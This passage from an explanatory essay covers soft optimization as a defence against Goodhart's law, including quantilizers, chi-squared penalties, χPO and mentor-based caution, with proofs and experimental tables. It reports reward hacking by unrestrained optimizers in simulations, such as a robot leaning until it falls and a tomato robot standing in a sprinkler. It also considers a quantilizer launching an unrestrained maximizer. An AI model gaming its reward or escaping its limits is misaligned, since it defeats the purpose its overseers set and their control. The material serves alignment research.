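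| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 1/10 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 1/300 | 3.02 | 0.3 | 2.72 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 1/10,000 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The guarantee is best at about q = 1/300, or 8 bits. Lowering q to 1/10,000 adds less than one standard deviation of proxy score but makes the guarantee far worse than simple imitation's.

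The guarantee weakens if the proxy can also understate value. Suppose the proxy ignores side effects that add 100 to the value of half of ordinary plans and subtract 100 from the other half. The proxy is right on average, but the top-scoring plans could all come from the harmful half. MIRI mentions a similar weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey proves that with no limit on understatement, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no performance guarantee. A bound on how often the recovered and human latents disagree avoids this problem, because errors in either direction count as disagreements and can't cancel.

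Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training each one to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. The proxies were easy to exploit:

- A car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A walking robot got its proxy reward for leaning forward. The optimizer leaned until it fell over.
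- A pinball player got its proxy reward from the game's score. The optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three tasks. But they did somewhat worse than imitating all the demonstrations with the car and in pinball, and only the robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better. This is weak support for the method, especially since pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. A lack of data may explain some of the weak results, since the top 1% of demonstrations contains about 38 examples for the robot but only 9 for the car and 4 for pinball.

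### Decisions in sequence

Like other limits on individual actions, a quantilizer's limit gets looser over many decisions. Five decisions with q = 1/1,000 can make a sequence of actions 10¹⁵ times (about 50 bits) more likely than it is under the base distribution.

Limiting each decision separately is harmless if each one does its damage independently, because the expected damage from each decision, and so the total, still grows by at most a factor of 1/q. But when the damage requires a particular combination of decisions, this approach is dangerous. For example, every line of a harmful program can be ordinary code, so limiting individual lines doesn't prevent the AI from writing the program.

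The AI could instead pick from the top fraction of complete plans, which restores the original guarantee but gives up much more performance. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions whose scores each follow a standard normal distribution. Quantilizing each decision with q = 1/1,000 gives an expected total score of about 337, compared with about 33.7 for quantilizing the whole plan with the same q.

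An AI also usually can't write out a whole plan in advance, because it has to react to what happens. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposes sampling each action given the earlier ones, so that the complete plan still follows the permitted distribution. This works in principle, but the AI has to know how likely each partial plan is to lead to a high-scoring complete one. A commenter suspects that plans can rarely be divided up exactly in this way.

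### Limiting the chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan limit the states an AI reaches, so small changes in many decisions count together. They compare two policies by their *occupancy measures*, the share of time each policy spends in each state taking each action, with later times counting less. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

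true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy in standard deviations. The proof has three steps:

1. Subtract r times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². For the remainder, this is √((1 − r²) · χ²).
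3. Under the new policy, the remainder's average is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 3, for example, a proxy gain of 1.2 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of about 0.49.

Developers can maximize the right-hand side by penalizing the policy for diverging from the base policy. If the result is above zero, the true reward has improved. Otherwise, they can keep the base policy, though they may have to do so even when better policies exist. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero.

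The correlation can also be hard to measure. In the quantilizer example, one plan in a million is 1,000 standard deviations worse than its proxy score indicates. These misjudged plans contribute as much variance to the true value as everything else combined, which lowers r to 0.71. But a random sample of 100,000 plans would contain none of them about 90% of the time. In that case the proxy would look perfect, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

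Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five simulated environments. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, and an unrestrained policy blocked motorway entrances so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The pandemic proxy omitted the political damage from some decisions, and the diabetes proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. For a language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the "true" reward. In a small grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes appear watered.

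The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. For states visited, it shows the better of two versions, one of which ignores the actions taken.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states visited | Chi-squared on states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
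| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

(For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalizing actions and penalizing states visited are the same thing.)

These results are good evidence that a penalty prevents the worst outcomes, since optimization without one was disastrous in every environment. They also support penalizing the states visited, which made a large difference in the diabetes simulation. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less clear. It is large for the tomato robot but small in most other cases, and KL did better in the pandemic environment.

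The performance lost also varied widely. Policies trained directly on the true reward scored −0.93 in traffic, −43.4 in diabetes and −2.65 in the pandemic. The chi-squared penalty therefore achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and diabetes, but only 16% in the pandemic. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best penalty strength for each method, which developers couldn't identify without measuring the true reward.

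### Chi-squared limits in language models

Developers often train language models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The implied reward for an answer is β log u, where u is the answer's density ratio and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes χPO, a one-line change to DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty. In DPO, an answer's implied reward is β log u, where u is its probability after training divided by its probability before. χPO changes this to β(u + log u). Suppose one answer's implied reward is 6.9β higher than that of another answer whose probability hasn't changed. DPO makes the first answer about 1,000 times likelier than before, but χPO makes it only about 6 times likelier.

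χPO's main guarantee depends on *coverage*, measured by a policy's average density ratio, which is 1 + χ². The amount of data an ordinary greedy method needs depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, whereas the amount χPO needs depends only on the coverage of the policy that developers want to match. The trained model can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than the original. This suggests that some overoptimization comes from using the data badly rather than from having too little. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on the method to protect labellers' privacy or handle unreliable labels.

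These results assume that people's preferences are noisy evidence of the true reward. If the labellers see only the satellite image and prefer a painted forest, χPO cannot correct their preference. It protects against errors in learning from labels, but a recovered latent could be wrong because the labels themselves are wrong.

### Whether restraint makes the target bigger

Gillen argues that restraint makes it easier to give an AI acceptable values, because more sets of values become safe. He proposes that the AI should know how reliable its representation of the goal is and limit its optimization accordingly.

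The reliability measure is a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on the average error for new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Developers can get one by testing the AI on examples they kept out of training. In Gillen's version, the AI has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and the bound limits how surprised this distribution would be, on average, by the true values of ordinary policies. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

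1. If no policy becomes more than 1/q times likelier, the average surprise grows by at most 1/q, once a constant has been added to keep it from being negative.
2. The AI considers every utility function that is consistent with this larger bound.
3. It chooses the distribution over policies whose average value is highest under the worst of those functions.

The result is often a quantilizer. It can also leave out the very top-scoring policies if their value is too uncertain.

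The argument seems right that limiting the optimizer makes the target larger. By the tolerance formula, cutting an optimizer from 50 bits to 10 allows its concept to be wrong about a trillion times as often, and many more concepts meet that looser standard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which a safe reward function must contain a prohibitive amount of information about the true one. That amount depends partly on how reliably a capable agent can bring about each outcome, so restricting what the agent can achieve might reduce it.

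How much larger the target becomes depends on the error bound developers can obtain. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%. If we know only that a concept is wrong at most 16% of the time, 2.6 bits of optimization could make every choice wrong. If we knew the true rate was 1.8%, we would know that this takes at least 5.8 bits. Test cases help, but a million cases without a mistake only show that the error rate is probably below three in a million. With that bound, q has to be at least 1/333 to keep mistakes below one in 1,000.

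One commenter says this approach limits the damage from Goodhart's law without eliminating it. Gillen agrees, but expects the damage to stay constant as AI improves, because the optimizer gains strength only when the proxy becomes more reliable. His expectation is correct if the proxy's measured reliability keeps up with the optimizer's real strength.

Gillen also hopes to use restrained AI for single tasks, such as running an experiment. The AI would avoid outcomes unlike its training data because their value is uncertain, so people wouldn't have to list everything that could go wrong. This would be a large practical advantage, but it depends on whether the AI can recognize unfamiliar outcomes.

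### Caution about an uncertain concept

An AI could be especially careful where the human latent is uncertain given the recovered one, instead of limiting all optimization equally. Suppose that correctly choosing a living forest is worth 1 and mistaking a dead forest for a living one is worth −1,000. If a green satellite image leaves a 1% chance that the trees are dead, choosing the forest based on the image alone has an expected value of about −9. If an independent ground survey with the same error rate also shows living trees, the chance falls to about 0.01% and the expected value rises to about 0.9. The cautious AI therefore orders the survey before choosing.

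*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) builds caution into the agent's beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. After a long run of high rewards from familiar behaviour, it has much to lose from a novel scheme that might lead to −L. If L is a million, a one-in-a-million chance of −L cancels a gain of 1. When the predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes over.

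Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with its best mentor shrinks toward zero over time, while it needs the mentors' guidance for exploration less and less often. They also prove that if a sufficiently simple program can recognize an event, the agent's optimizing policy never causes that event before a mentor has. This guarantee doesn't require a list of dangerous events in advance, but it covers only events with simple descriptions, and nobody knows whether "beings that seem happy but experience nothing" has one. It also stops applying to an event once a mentor has caused it.

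All such methods can fail if the AI is confident and wrong. An optimizer that avoids states marked as uncertain can still choose a misjudged state that the AI failed to mark. If these unmarked states have total base probability δ′, the chance of choosing one with n bits of optimization is at most 2ⁿδ′. If the AI recognizes 99.9% of its potential mistakes, δ′ is 1,000 times smaller than the original disagreement rate, so the optimizer can apply about 10 more bits before reaching the same bound. If the AI recognizes none of them, as with the concept that leaves out whether a dam will break, avoiding marked states does not improve the bound.

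Gillen thinks uncertainty may be easier to get right than values, because it could be enough to become less certain as states get further from the training data. This is plausible for states that look strange, but a painted forest is close to ordinary forests in a satellite image, however different it is on the ground. The rule therefore needs a measure of distance that includes the differences people care about. For this reason, caution works best alongside a limit on selection. If the disagreement rate is one in a million, a detector catches 99.9% of mistakes, and a quantilizer uses q = 1/1,000, the chance of a mistake is at most one in a million.

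### When restraint is not enough, or too much

All these limits depend on the base distribution being safe. If an ordinary human plan leads to disaster one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 could cause a disaster one time in 10. A learned model of human behaviour may also overestimate how often people take dangerous actions.

The base distribution also determines whether the AI might delegate its work to an unrestrained optimizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if delegation counted as bizarre. But software engineers regularly build optimizers. If one plan in 1,000 launched a powerful maximizer, and those plans scored highest, our quantilizer would launch one every time. Gillen accepts that quantilizers don't always preserve their own restraint, and suggests penalizing plans that give the AI much more power than expected.

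Some tasks may need more optimization than the error permits. In Gillen's very rough comparison, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 is about as capable as the best of 1,000 people. That might be useful for many research tasks, but it is far from what people imagine a superintelligence doing. A better base distribution could reduce the optimization needed. If specialists produce a working plan once in 1,000 attempts and the general public does so once in a billion, starting from the specialists saves about 20 bits of optimization. However, the recovered latent has to be just as accurate for the specialists' plans, which may be much less familiar.

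A less restrained competitor may also do better, at least for a while. How much better depends on how value is distributed. If values are normally distributed, going from 10 to 20 bits of optimization raises the average from 3.37 to 4.95 standard deviations. If the probability of a value above x is instead 1/x³, the average rises from 15 to 150. Restraint would therefore be hardest to maintain in fields where a few exceptional ideas are worth far more than the rest.

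The commenter who said that Gillen's approach only limits the damage also worries that developers will always want to allow a little more optimization and will notice too late that they have gone too far. Gillen agrees, but hopes developers will be slightly less tempted to adjust q if it is calculated from a measured bound than if somebody picked it by hand. If values are normally distributed, going from 10 bits of optimization to 11 raises the average value by only about 0.19 standard deviations, but doubles the largest possible chance of a mistake.
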